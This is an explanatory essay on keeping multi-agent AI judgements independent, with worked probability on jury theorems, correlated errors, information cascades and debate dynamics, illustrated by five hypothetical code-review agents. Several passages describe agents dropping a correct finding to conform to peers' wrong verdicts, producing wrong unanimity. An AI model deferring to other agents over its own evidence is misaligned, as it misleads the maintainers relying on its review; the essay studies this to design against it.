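# Keeping judgements independent in groups of AI agents: blind commitment, separate contexts and aggregation before discussion

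## What counts as an independent judgement, and three ways to protect it

Developers often ask several AI agents the same important question and treat their agreement as a check on the answer. An agent here is a language model that runs with its own instructions and input, usually inside software that lets it open files, use tools and exchange messages with other agents. The check works only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. Agents that read one another's answers before settling on their own may gain information, but they may also adopt one another's mistakes, in which case five matching answers can be little better evidence than one.

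Designers use three procedures to keep agents' judgements independent. Blind commitment fixes and records each agent's verdict before the agent sees any other. Separate contexts prevent agents from seeing each other's working material. Early aggregation counts or combines the verdicts before any discussion starts. Long before AI, theorists of juries and elections asked when many votes are better than one, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

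### Five reviewers and one code change

Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all offer agents that look for security flaws in a proposed code change before it becomes part of a program. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes running several independent agents and requiring them to agree before anyone approves the change. Suppose a project does this with five agents.

The change they review is real. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the flaw it introduced in Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. A WebAssembly module keeps references in tables, some of which it defines and some of which it imports. One numbering covers all the module's tables and another covers only those it defines, so the same number can refer to two different tables. The change made a function that fills tables expect a number from the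 second numbering, but an older piece of code that calls the function still supplies one from the first. A reviewer cannot see this mismatch from the changed lines alone and has to read the calling code, which the change did not touch.

In a shared chat, the five hypothetical reviewers post in turn, and each reads all the earlier messages before answering, so the third sees two verdicts before giving its own. Perhaps the first reviewer opened the caller and posted what it found. The third had read only the changed lines and was going to answer "safe". Now it opens the caller too, sees the mismatch it had missed, and answers "flawed" because it has learned a new fact.

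But perhaps the first two reviewers read only the changed lines and post "safe". The third opens the caller and has the mismatch in its context, but after reading two "safe" verdicts it answers "safe" as well. The fourth and fifth read three matching verdicts and add two more. The maintainer, who decides whether to merge the change, sees five "safe" votes out of five. This outcome is usually called wrong unanimity, and here it includes the one reviewer that had the decisive fact.

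If the five reviewers run separately, each gets the change, its description and the code, but nothing from the others. The reviewer that found the mismatch reports it, and the maintainer sees four votes against one, which is a reason to look again. But the reviewer that needed the tip never gets it. Whether separation helps therefore depends partly on whether it more often preserves a dissenting vote or blocks a useful message.

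In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how another agent's message affects a receiving agent's answer. They kept the receiver's task and evidence the same and showed it no message, the other agent's actual message, or a version of that message with the conclusion reversed. They call it substitution when the receiver would have been right alone but switches to the sender's wrong answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that an agent can also switch from one wrong answer to another, which raises agreement without changing accuracy. A yes-or-no question doesn't reveal this kind of switch.

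### Independence, once the truth is fixed

A reviewer's verdict is the answer it gives. Here that is "flawed" or "safe", but it could also be a score, a probability or a vote between several options. Its context is all the text it can read when it produces the verdict: the instructions, the code, the files it has opened and any messages from other reviewers. While a model is at work, another agent's opinion can reach it only through its context, so whoever controls the contexts can control how reviewers influence one another more fully than any experimenter has been able to with a human jury.

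Independence needs more care, because competent reviewers ought to agree a good deal of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, make the point with jurors. If one competent juror thinks the defendant guilty, guilt becomes more likely, and so does a "guilty" from the next juror. Their opinions go together because both track the facts, and nobody would want to remove that. The condition behind the classical jury theorem, which says that larger groups are more often right, therefore fixes the truth first. Once you know the true answer, one agent's verdict should tell you nothing more about another's. With *x* for the truth and *o*₁ and *o*₂ for two verdicts:

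Pr(*o*₂ | *o*₁, *x*) = Pr(*o*₂ | *x*)

Two reviewers are not independent in this sense if, among code changes that contain a flaw, learning that one reviewer said "safe" makes you more confident that the other did too.

Independence is a matter of degree. Suppose two reviewers are each wrong on 20 of 100 changes. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 4 of the 100, a fifth of a fifth. If their errors are identical, both will be wrong on 20. The error correlation, ρ, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. At 12 shared errors, halfway between, it is 0.5. Five such reviewers would all be wrong on about one change in 3,000 if their errors were unrelated, and on one in five if their errors were identical. The effective number of votes, n_eff, calculated from ρ and the size of the group, is the number of independent agents that would be as informative as the actual group.

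Any such figure depends heavily on what counts as the verdict. If one reviewer gives a vague warning about bounds on the right line of the Wasmtime change, and another explains the mismatch between the numberings, both have voted "flawed", but only the second has found the flaw. Yang and colleagues give credit only for the explanation. A tally of yes-or-no votes would count the two reviewers as agreeing, even though they disagree about what is wrong.

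The word "independent" also calls for caution. Engineers commonly use it for agents that did not communicate. Hao and colleagues say they use it only in this sense and make no claim about statistical independence. Agents that did not communicate can still have a ρ close to 1.

### Answers, reasons and evidence

The reviewer that learned something in the chat and the one that gave way had each read a colleague's message, but the messages contained different kinds of information. An agent can share its answer, its reasons, or the evidence behind them, and what the reader can do with the message depends on which of these it contains.

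An agent that receives only a bare answer ("safe") has no reasoning to examine. It can follow or ignore the answer, perhaps after guessing how reliable the sender is. A count of answers has the same limitation. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), a model sees a question and a line reporting how many experts, friends or other models answered yes, but none of their arguments. If it changes its answer, the only new information it has is that others hold that view. Moving to an answer because others hold it is conformity in the strict sense.

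Reasons give the reader a specific claim to test, such as "the caller uses the full numbering", which a bare verdict like "flawed" does not. But a fluent argument can be wrong, and reasons usually come with the answer they support, so an agent that changes its mind after reading both may be responding to either. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) separates the two effects by varying what the receiving agent sees: the full message, the final answer alone, the reasoning with the final answer removed, or no peer message.

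The caller's code itself is evidence. A reviewer with that code in its context can reach its own conclusion without trusting anyone else's reading of it. Descriptions of multi-agent systems often blur this distinction between evidence and conclusions. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), each agent holds a different passage of text and is invited to incorporate a peer's reasoning, but the message it receives contains only the peer's conclusion, in the form of an extracted answer.

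Sharing evidence among reviewers can reduce blind imitation, but if they all work from the same misleading file, it will affect all their judgements and can lead them to the same error.

### What each protection closes

Separate contexts protect independence earliest, while an agent is still forming its view. Each reviewer works from its own input, without the others' transcripts, notes or conclusions. This blocks the broadest source of influence, since half-finished remarks and a colleague's choice of which file to open can steer a reviewer well before anyone announces a verdict. Yang and colleagues run every review in an isolated container, with no record of any review discussion and with network access only to the model's provider. However, isolating the machines is not enough in general. If a coordinating agent reads the first review and then writes the instructions for the second, the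 contexts are no longer separate, even though the two reviewers never communicate directly.

In blind commitment, the system records each agent's verdict before showing that agent any others, and the recorded verdict can't be changed. Whatever an agent has read before answering, it can't see how the others voted and then side with the majority.

In early aggregation, the system combines the agents' verdicts, or at least counts and stores them, before it lets the agents talk. This prevents the discussion from changing the votes. Models usually discuss by debating, which means that they read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. A system that counts votes only after the last round has no record of what the agents thought at the start. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) recommends collecting judgements before agents read one another's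 answers, and treating everything said in later rounds as argument rather than as votes. The five reviewers could then still discuss the Wasmtime change, and the maintainer could still learn about the caller, but a late "safe" would not replace an early "flawed".

The protections act at different moments, so a system can have one without another. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for working out which part of a multi-agent system caused a failure. In its full form, the agents write self-assessments, read everyone else's, question one another, and then vote in private. The vote is blind because no agent sees another's ballot, but the agents' contexts are not separate because each has already read whom the others suspect.

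Agents can also have separate contexts without committing blindly. Five reviewers can sit in five sealed containers while each prompt reports that three colleagues have so far voted "safe". Their contexts are otherwise separate, but they share the information most likely to cause a bandwagon. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that pressure to conform arises in voting as well as in discussion if agents can observe each other's votes. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) treats the visibility of the tally and the visibility of the voters' names as separate settings, which the experimenters switch on and off. Aggregating before discussion also does little on its own. If the reviewers announce their votes in turn, the count records votes that have already influenced one another, including any cascade, in which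 later agents follow earlier choices and stop adding information of their own.

### Errors from contact and errors from common origin

All three protections restrict what passes between agents, but agents that exchange nothing can still be wrong together. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that verdicts are independent given the truth if no verdict causes another and the truth is their only common cause. Contact between agents breaks the first condition, and a common origin breaks the second. They give the example of sunshine making every juror a little more lenient, which pushes the jurors' errors in the same direction even if they never talk. They also imagine a team of doctors who rely on one pregnancy test that gives a false negative, in which case the doctors would share the error even if they worked in separate rooms.

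Language models have more in common than jurors do. Five reviewers may be five copies of the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Different models may still have learned from overlapping text, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) identifies shared alignment preferences and anchors in the prompt as further reasons for correlated errors. The reviewers also read the same description of the change. If it describes the change as routine, all five may check only the changed lines and wrongly record "safe", even though each judged blind, in its own container, before any discussion.

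Reid and colleagues describe the same problem in fraud detection. Five agents with different jobs are all variants of one base model, which misreads a particular linguistic pattern. Fraudsters find the pattern, all five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. *The End of Code Review* warns that if one model family both writes and reviews code, the reviewer may fail to flag the kind of flaw that the writer tends to produce.

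The cause of a shared mistake can be hard to identify. In one real case, a nine-line change to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program would later free. Yang and colleagues gave the change to eight different models in isolation, and four of them reported a leaked buffer, a related but different fault. Because the models worked separately, contact cannot explain their agreement. Similar training might explain it, or the code might simply look more like a leak than like the actual fault.

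Fadel and colleagues conclude that the two sources need different remedies, one in the protocol and one in the model. To tell the sources apart, they use a solo control in which the same agents answer again for the same number of rounds, but each sees only its own earlier text. The group and solo runs start from an identical first round, so any later difference comes from what the agents read of each other, apart from randomness in the models' replies. Without this comparison, an experimenter may blame the discussion for changes that the models would have made anyway.

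The remedies may not divide so neatly. With separate contexts, each reviewer can be given different files or instructions, which removes some of the common input even though the weights stay the same. Whether this makes the reviewers' errors noticeably less alike has to be measured.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Mathematics shows what follows from a given degree of correlation or order of speaking, but it cannot establish how correlated real models are. Experiments on people show how social influence works in groups, though people, unlike models, are never exact copies of one another. Measurements of models that do not communicate isolate the effect of common origin. To isolate the effect of contact, experiments change one message and hold everything else fixed. Tests of the procedures themselves are the most relevant to a designer's decision, but switching procedures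 often changes several things at once, including how much computation each agent gets. Working systems show what people build and what it costs them, but without a comparison group they cannot show that a protection caused a good result.

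## The mathematics of correlated errors

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet argued that a majority vote is more reliable than any one voter. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) states his jury theorem with four assumptions. The group chooses between two options by simple majority, each voter is right more than half the time, all voters are right equally often, and they vote independently. It follows that any odd-numbered group of three or more is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

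Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time. With three independent voters, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Five independent voters raise this to 83.7% and nine to 90.1%.

These percentages apply before the votes are counted. Once the votes are in, the margin matters more than the size of the group. If *p* is each voter's chance of being right and the majority leads by *d* votes, the majority is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1−*p*)/*p*)^*d*). *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. With five independent code reviewers of the same quality, a 3–2 majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a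 single reviewer, while a 5–0 majority is right 98.6% of the time. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from lopsided votes, but shared errors also produce lopsided votes.

### Averaging correlated errors

The effect of correlation is easiest to derive for numerical estimates, such as a severity score for a flaw. Let each of *n* agents make an error with variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum contains *n* terms of σ², one for each agent, and *n*(*n*−1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

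Var(average) = σ²(1 + (*n*−1)ρ)/*n*

With independent errors the variance would be σ²/*n*. Setting σ²/n_eff equal to the actual variance gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = *n*/(1 + (*n*−1)ρ)

As *n* grows, n_eff approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of only 0.1, a committee of a thousand does no better on this measure than about ten independent voters. Kohli (2026) measured a correlation of roughly 0.39 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. For nine judges at ρ = 0.39, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.39 = 4.12, so n_eff is about 2.2, and the ceiling is about 2.6. Five judges already supply 1.95 effective votes, so the last four together add less than a quarter of a vote. If the nine then debated and ρ rose to 0.8, n_eff would fall to 1.2.

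In practice, error correlation varies between pairs of agents. If the agents' errors have similar variances, the formula still holds with the mean correlation over all pairs. *SynthAVE* (2026) applies it to 21 judge configurations, some of which differ only in their prompts. The mean correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The overall mean of 0.36 gives about 2.6 effective votes, though the panel still outperformed each member.

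An error that all agents make on every question is a separate problem. Suppose five reviewers each rate severity one point too low, plus or minus some noise of their own. Averaging shrinks the noise and leaves the missing point where it was. If *b* is the shared bias, the expected squared error of the average is

*b*² + σ²(1 + (*n*−1)ρ)/*n*

and no number of agents reduces the first term. Nor does ρ reveal the bias, because correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together around their own averages. The five reviewers could have ρ = 0, and so a full five effective votes, and still all be a point too low.

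With yes-or-no verdicts, a shared leaning does show up in ρ, provided that the calculation includes both questions whose true answer is yes and questions whose true answer is no. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) tracked daily calls on large US-listed stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When all three models made a call on the same stock in a calm market, all three calls were "buy" 97.0% of the time. The models were therefore almost always right together when the stock rose and wrong together when it fell. Their error correlation was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. In Zhang's mathematical model, the majority is right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for equally accurate independent voters.

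Models that always said "buy" would still meet the formal definition of independence. Once you knew that the stock fell, knowing one model's answer wouldn't help you predict the next model's, which would be "buy" anyway. But the models would not be competent when the stock falls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) therefore pairs independence with competence. In the version of Condorcet's theorem that holds the truth fixed, judges must be right more than half the time both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent.

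### When diversity helps an average

Another exact formula relates a group's error to how much its members differ. For estimates *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with average *x̄*, and a true value *t*:

(*x̄* − *t*)² = average of (*xᵢ* − *t*)² − average of (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

The squared error of the group's average estimate equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates, which measures the group's diversity. This identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any set of estimates, whether or not the agents are independent.

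If three agents estimate a risk as 54, 60 and 72 when the true value is 60, their average is 62 and the group's squared error is 4. The individual squared errors are 36, 0 and 144, which average 60, and the diversity is 56.

More diversity does not necessarily reduce the group's error, because the changes that increase diversity can also increase the average individual error. If the two outer estimates move further out, to 48 and 78, diversity rises from 56 to 152, but the average individual error rises by the same amount, from 60 to 156, so the group's error is still 4.

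Adding independent random noise to agents' estimates makes the group less accurate, even though it lowers ρ and so raises n_eff. If the noise has variance τ², the average individual error rises by τ², but the expected diversity rises by only τ²(1 − 1/*n*), so the group's expected error grows by τ²/*n*. For example, the average of nine agents with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.39 has variance 0.46. If each agent adds noise of variance 1, ρ halves and n_eff rises from 2.2 to 3.5, but the variance of the average rises to 0.57. A designer who makes agents disagree by giving them odd personas or more random sampling could get this result, so n_eff is only worth comparing between groups whose members are about equally accurate.

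### Why n_eff does not fix the accuracy of a vote

A panel with an n_eff of 2.6 can differ in accuracy from two or three independent voters. The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how often the share of correct votes falls below one half, which can vary widely even when the variance of that share is the same. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates accuracy by treating the share of correct votes as a bell curve with the variance that n_eff implies. For nine independent voters who are right 70% of the time, this gives 90.5%, close to the true 90.1%, but the approximation can be far off when voters are correlated.

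Suppose that, with probability 0.3, all nine voters share a single answer, which is right 70% of the time. Otherwise they vote independently, each again right 70% of the time. The correlation between any two voters is 0.3, and n_eff is 9/3.4, or about 2.6. The majority is right with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.901, or about 84%. Three independent voters would reach 78.4%, and five would still be slightly less accurate than these nine. Eight of the nine votes are redundant on the 30% of questions where the voters share an answer, but all nine are independent on the rest.

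The same accuracy and almost the same correlation can arise in less favourable ways. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) works with an older model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise relies on private judgement. If the leader is outside the group and also right 70% of the time, and each of the nine voters separately copies the leader's vote with a probability of about 0.55, the correlation between any two voters is 0.3. Differences in difficulty alone could produce almost the same correlation if each voter were right 95% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half, with no other link between voters.

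| Source of the correlation (each voter right 70% of the time, ρ about 0.3) | Majority of nine is right | Majority of a very large group is right |
|---|---|---|
| All share one answer on 30% of questions | 84% | 91% |
| Each copies an outside leader 55% of the time | 73% | 70% |
| Half the questions are easy and half misleading | 69% | 50% |

The bell-curve approximation gives 76% for all three cases. In the last case, nine voters do slightly worse than one. Adding more voters makes the result even worse, because a large group is almost certain to get the misleading questions wrong.

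A theorem in *Odds Law* explains the right-hand column. Let *S* stand for everything the voters share on a question, such as its difficulty or a misleading document, and let *p*(*S*) be each voter's chance of being right given *S*. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that *p*(*S*) is below one half. If the shared factors make some questions harder but never push *p*(*S*) below one half, the majority still converges on the right answer, but more slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the same limit from misleading evidence. It adds that verdicts are independent only conditional on all their shared causes, but some of those causes will almost always make voters more likely to be wrong than right. A designer would therefore learn more from the share of questions on which most agents err than from ρ.

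Kaniovski shows that pairwise correlation only loosely determines a majority's accuracy, even with three voters. If each is right 75% of the time and each pair has a correlation of 0.2, the majority may be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. At the bottom of the range, all three are right on 55% of questions, exactly two on 15%, exactly one on 30%, and never none. Wrong votes mostly come in pairs, which is just enough to win. At the top of the range, either a single voter is wrong and the other two outvote it, or all three are wrong, which happens on 10% of questions. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, but all three voters are right together more often in one than in the other. Kaniovski even finds a family of distributions for which the correlation ρ has no effect on the accuracy of a simple majority. Even with zero correlation between every pair, three voters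 who are each right half the time can have a majority that is right anywhere from 25% to 75% of the time.

### When correlation is small enough to ignore

A very low average correlation protects a large group, regardless of how the errors arise. Krishna Ladha proved a result of this kind in 1992. Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, summarises it as showing that the large-group half of Condorcet's theorem holds as long as the average correlation between voters is small enough. Ladha's condition is an upper limit on that average, and according to Kaniovski the limit falls as the jury grows.

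The variance formula shows why limiting the average correlation can be enough to make a majority reliable. In a very large group, the share of correct votes has a variance of about ρ*p*(1−*p*). If voters are right 70% of the time, the majority fails only when that share drops from its mean of 0.7 to 0.5 or below. Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability that a quantity falls a given distance below its mean, limits the chance of this to 0.21ρ/(0.21ρ + 0.04). At ρ = 0.01, the majority is wrong at most 5% of the time, whatever the pattern of dependence. At ρ = 0.3, the bound is 61%, which is too weak to be useful.

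Pivato extends Ladha's result to questions with more than two answers and to many other voting rules, on the condition that the average correlation shrinks toward zero as the group grows. This can happen in a sparse social network, where each new voter has ties to only a few others. The condition can also hold after discussion if nobody is too influential. Adding copies of one language model doesn't meet it, because each new copy is about as correlated with the existing copies as they are with one another.

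### Rules that take the dependence into account

If agents' errors are correlated, a designer can try to change the agents or change how the system counts their votes. In 1984, Shapley and Grofman showed in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* that, for independent voters choosing between two answers that are equally likely beforehand, the best rule weights each vote in proportion to log(*p*/(1−*p*)), where *p* is the voter's probability of being right. Under this rule, a voter who is right 90% of the time outweighs two who are right 70% of the time. Shapley and Grofman also examined dependent voters, and Pivato credits them with showing that, for some patterns of correlation, majority vote could be less reliable than a rule in which an extra vote for an answer can count against it.

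This can happen when the correlation between votes depends on the true state. Suppose each of the five code reviewers votes "safe" on 80% of sound changes, independently. On flawed changes, there is a 40% chance that the flaw falls in a blind spot they all share, in which case all five vote "safe". Otherwise, each votes "safe" 10% of the time, independently. Exactly four "safe" votes occur on 41% of sound changes and fewer than one in 3,000 flawed ones, so they are strong evidence that the change is sound. Five occur on 33% of sound changes and 40% of flawed ones, so a unanimous "safe" vote is weak evidence of a flaw.

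Li and Hai (2026) analyse the general case in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. In their model, each agent has an underlying score, part of which is common to the whole committee, and approves a proposal if the score is on the right side of a cutoff. They find that when scores are more correlated for bad proposals than for good ones, near-unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a moderate majority. They also derive a floor for the error rate of a majority vote in an infinitely large committee, Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *p* is the probability that each agent is right, and ρ is the correlation between the underlying scores. For agents who are right 80% of the time with ρ = 0.5, the floor is about 12%, compared with an error rate of 20% for one agent. The correlation between votes can't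 be substituted for ρ, because it is usually lower.

To study how many approvals a committee should require, Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, including code review. They used half the items to choose a threshold for each committee and the other half to test it. The loss counted wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected proposals, with a range of relative weights for the two errors. Simple majority had an average loss of 60.25. A threshold that reflected the weights but treated the agents as independent reduced it to 52.50, and modelling the dependence as well reduced it to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighting the two errors, which requires no knowledge of correlations. Still, modelling the dependence changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases.

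A threshold uses only the number of votes. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, also use who agreed with whom. An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, gives each judge a leaning of its own and each pair of judges a coupling, a number for how strongly they tend to vote alike. With votes *J* equal to 0 or 1, the log-odds that the true answer is 1 take the form

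*b*₀ + Σ *aⱼJⱼ* + Σ *bⱼₖJⱼJₖ*

where the last sum runs over pairs. If the couplings are the same whichever answer is true, the pair terms vanish and the best rule is a weighted vote. If they differ, agreement between two particular judges is evidence in itself.

Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrate this on their conference poster with three judges. Judges 2 and 3 tend to agree when the truth is 0 and to disagree when it is 1. The votes are 0, 1 and 1, so the majority says 1, but 0 is more probable. This can happen even when each judge is right 70% of the time, whatever the truth. Suppose judge 1 is independent of the others. When the truth is 0, judges 2 and 3 always vote alike, so both wrongly say 1 on 30% of questions. When the truth is 1, both say 1 on 40% of questions, and exactly one of them does on the remaining 60%. The observed votes then have probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if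 the truth is 0 and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 if it is 1. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, 0 has a 64% chance of being right given these votes. Someone who assumed that all three judges were independent would have given 1 a 70% chance.

In a starker example from the paper, assuming independence gives answer 1 a probability of 0.968, while the correct calculation gives 0.038. But two of the three judges in that example are worse than chance, so it is less informative about panels that a developer would assemble.

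On real data, with six models judging relevance, toxicity and the accuracy of summaries, the full Ising model was right on 90%, 79% and 68% of test items, against 80%, 69% and 60% for a simple majority. Kohli was less optimistic about better aggregation methods. On the nine-judge panel, established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The two results are compatible because the methods Kohli names, accuracy weighting and a standard procedure for estimating each judge's error rates, both assume independence.

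Modelling the dependence takes a lot of data. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted their models without knowing the right answers, but they used between 1,000 and 3,000 items for each task. Five reviewers form ten pairs, so there are twenty couplings to estimate if each pair's coupling differs between sound and flawed changes. A project that reviews a few dozen important changes a year could not estimate these with any confidence.

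## The theory of seeing other answers first

The formulas in the previous section take the correlation between agents as given. Models of communication show how some of it arises. They typically start with agents whose errors are unrelated and calculate how accurate the group becomes after the agents see one another's answers. The group can end up less accurate than a blind vote, about as accurate, or much more accurate, depending on what the agents pass on and how they use it.

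### Nine reviewers in a queue

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled people who choose between two options one after another. Each person sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Each also has a private signal, evidence that points to the right option with probability *p*. Given which option is right, the signals are independent of one another. For example, nine code reviewers might vote in turn on whether a change is flawed, where half of all changes are flawed and each reviewer's signal is right 70% of the time (*p* = 0.7).

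The first reviewer has only its own signal, so its vote follows it. Suppose it votes "flawed". The second reviewer can infer the first one's signal from this vote. If its own signal agrees, it also votes "flawed". If its own signal points to "safe", the two signals cancel out and the second reviewer tosses a coin.

If the first two votes differ, the signals behind them cancel out, and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first. But if both voted "flawed", the third reviewer votes "flawed" whatever its own signal. On a flawed change, two "flawed" votes occur if both signals are right, or if the first is right, the second is wrong and the coin lands on "flawed". The probability of this is *p*² + *p*(1−*p*)/2, or 59.5%. On a safe change, the probability of two "flawed" votes is only 19.5%. A third reviewer with a private signal of "safe" therefore still puts the chance that the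 change is flawed at 57%.

The fourth reviewer can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third vote. It makes the same calculation from the first two votes and also votes "flawed", as does every reviewer after it. This is a cascade, and in this model it never ends, even if "flawed" is the wrong verdict.

To find how often cascades are right, take the reviewers in pairs. The first pair starts a correct cascade with probability *p*(1+*p*)/2. With probability *p*(1−*p*) the pair splits, and the next pair starts afresh. Adding up the chances over all pairs gives

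Pr(correct cascade) = [*p*(1+*p*)/2] / [1 − *p*(1−*p*)] = *p*(1+*p*) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²))

With *p* = 0.7 this is 1.19/1.58, or about 75%. With the same signals, a majority of nine blind votes is right 90% of the time. A longer queue doesn't match this, because its accuracy levels off at about 75%.

Agreement among the nine reviewers in the queue also loses most of its value as evidence. They are unanimous whenever the first two agree, which happens 79% of the time, and a unanimous verdict is right 75% of the time. Nine blind votes are unanimous on only 4% of changes, but those unanimous verdicts are right 99.95% of the time. These figures assume that the reviewers' errors are unrelated. If all the reviewers shared one answer on 30% of changes, as in an earlier example, the blind majority would be right 84% of the time and the queue 74%.

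Each reviewer in the queue reasons correctly. By using the earlier votes, the third reviewer raises its own accuracy from 70% to 74%, and later ones reach 75%. But each vote is also evidence for everyone who reads it, and a reviewer that votes only to maximize its own accuracy has no reason to consider that. On average, only about two and a half reviewers vote before a cascade begins, however long the queue, and the votes after that don't reveal the reviewers' own evidence.

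The order in which reviewers answer can matter more than how accurate they are. If the first reviewer is right 71% of the time and the rest 70%, the second always defers to the first, and so does everyone after, so every reviewer is right 71% of the time. If the first is right only 69% of the time, the second relies on its own signal, and the third is already right 78% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the least accurate people may be better placed first, which is a reason not to open a discussion with the strongest model's verdict.

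Cascades depend on votes revealing little about each voter's own signal. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a model of herd behaviour in 1992, in which people choose from a continuous range of options instead of two. His herds can also be wrong, but Bikhchandani and colleagues attribute this to an extreme payoff rule that gives nothing for a near miss. They cite a proof by Lee that with a continuous range of actions, behaviour generally converges on the right one. Code reviewers could get the same benefit by reporting probabilities. After two signals of "flawed", the third reviewer would report a 93% chance of a flaw if its own signal agreed and 70% if it didn't, whereas its yes-or-no vote would be "flawed" in either case. If everyone reported accurate probabilities, the ninth reviewer would in effect have all nine signals and be right 90% of the time.

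A cascade is also fragile because it rests on very few votes. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private signal is enough to make the next person use their own evidence again. They calculate that if signals are right 75% of the time, an average of ten public signals per thousand people raises the chance of a correct cascade from 81% to 98%. Posting a test result in the chat could have this effect on the reviewers.

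### Averaging and double counting

The reviewers in the queue discount copied votes because they know a copied vote contains no new evidence. Agents that simply average what they read do not discount them, so they can count one early opinion several times.

Suppose three reviewers estimate the severity of a flaw, and their private estimates are *a*, *b* and *c*. The first posts *a*. The second averages its own estimate with the first and posts (*a* + *b*)/2. The third averages its own estimate with both posts, which gives *a*/2 + *b*/6 + *c*/3. Although the third reviewer weights all three numbers equally, half of its answer comes from the first reviewer's estimate. If the maintainer then averages the three posted numbers, the weights are 67% for *a*, 22% for *b* and 11% for *c*. If the private estimates are equally accurate and independent, the result is worth about two effective votes instead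 of three.

Morris DeGroot's 1974 model extends this to repeated rounds. In each round, every agent replaces its estimate with a weighted average of the estimates it reads, including its own, and the weights stay fixed. If *W* is the table of weights and *x* the list of estimates, then

*x*(next round) = *W* *x*(this round)

As long as every agent influences every other, at least indirectly, and gives some weight to its own estimate, the estimates converge on one number. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, points out that this number depends on the weighted initial opinions and not on any external truth. Depending on the network, some opinions can count far more than others. Suppose one of five reviewers, the central one, weighs all five estimates equally, while each of the other four splits its weight equally between the central reviewer's estimate and its own. The central reviewer's first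 estimate then gets 38% of the weight in the consensus, and each of the others gets 15%.

If every reviewer gives all five estimates equal weight, the group reaches the plain average of the first estimates in a single round, so the consensus is exactly as accurate as a blind average. The maintainer still loses useful information, because all five reviewers now report the same number whether their first estimates were nearly identical or spread over the whole scale.

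### Debate as a martingale

In a typical debate, the agents all answer at once and then revise, so no agent goes first. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) model this in *Debate or Vote* and find that extra rounds make no difference on average.

The theory represents an agent's belief as a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. These are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and you can think of them as the number of balls in an urn for each answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the balls. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer it has read, including its own. If α is the list of numbers and *c* is the list of answer counts, the update is α(new) = α(old) + *c*.

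Let five identical agents each start with 3.5 for the right answer and 1.5 for the wrong one, so that each is right 70% of the time. If all five answer correctly, everyone's numbers become 8.5 and 1.5, and belief in the right answer rises to 85%. If only three do, it falls to 65%. On average, 3.5 of the five answers are right, which leaves belief at 7 out of 10, or 70%. The same holds in every round:

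E[*p*(next round) | current beliefs] = *p*(this round)

where *p* is an agent's belief in the right answer. A process with this property is a martingale. Individual debates can go well or badly, but the expected probability of a correct answer never changes.

The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. Identical agents that all read one another and isolated agents that reread only their own answers meet this condition, but agents arranged in a line or ring may not. For differing agents that all read one another, Choi and colleagues show that the group's combined belief is still a martingale if every agent's initial belief has the same total weight.

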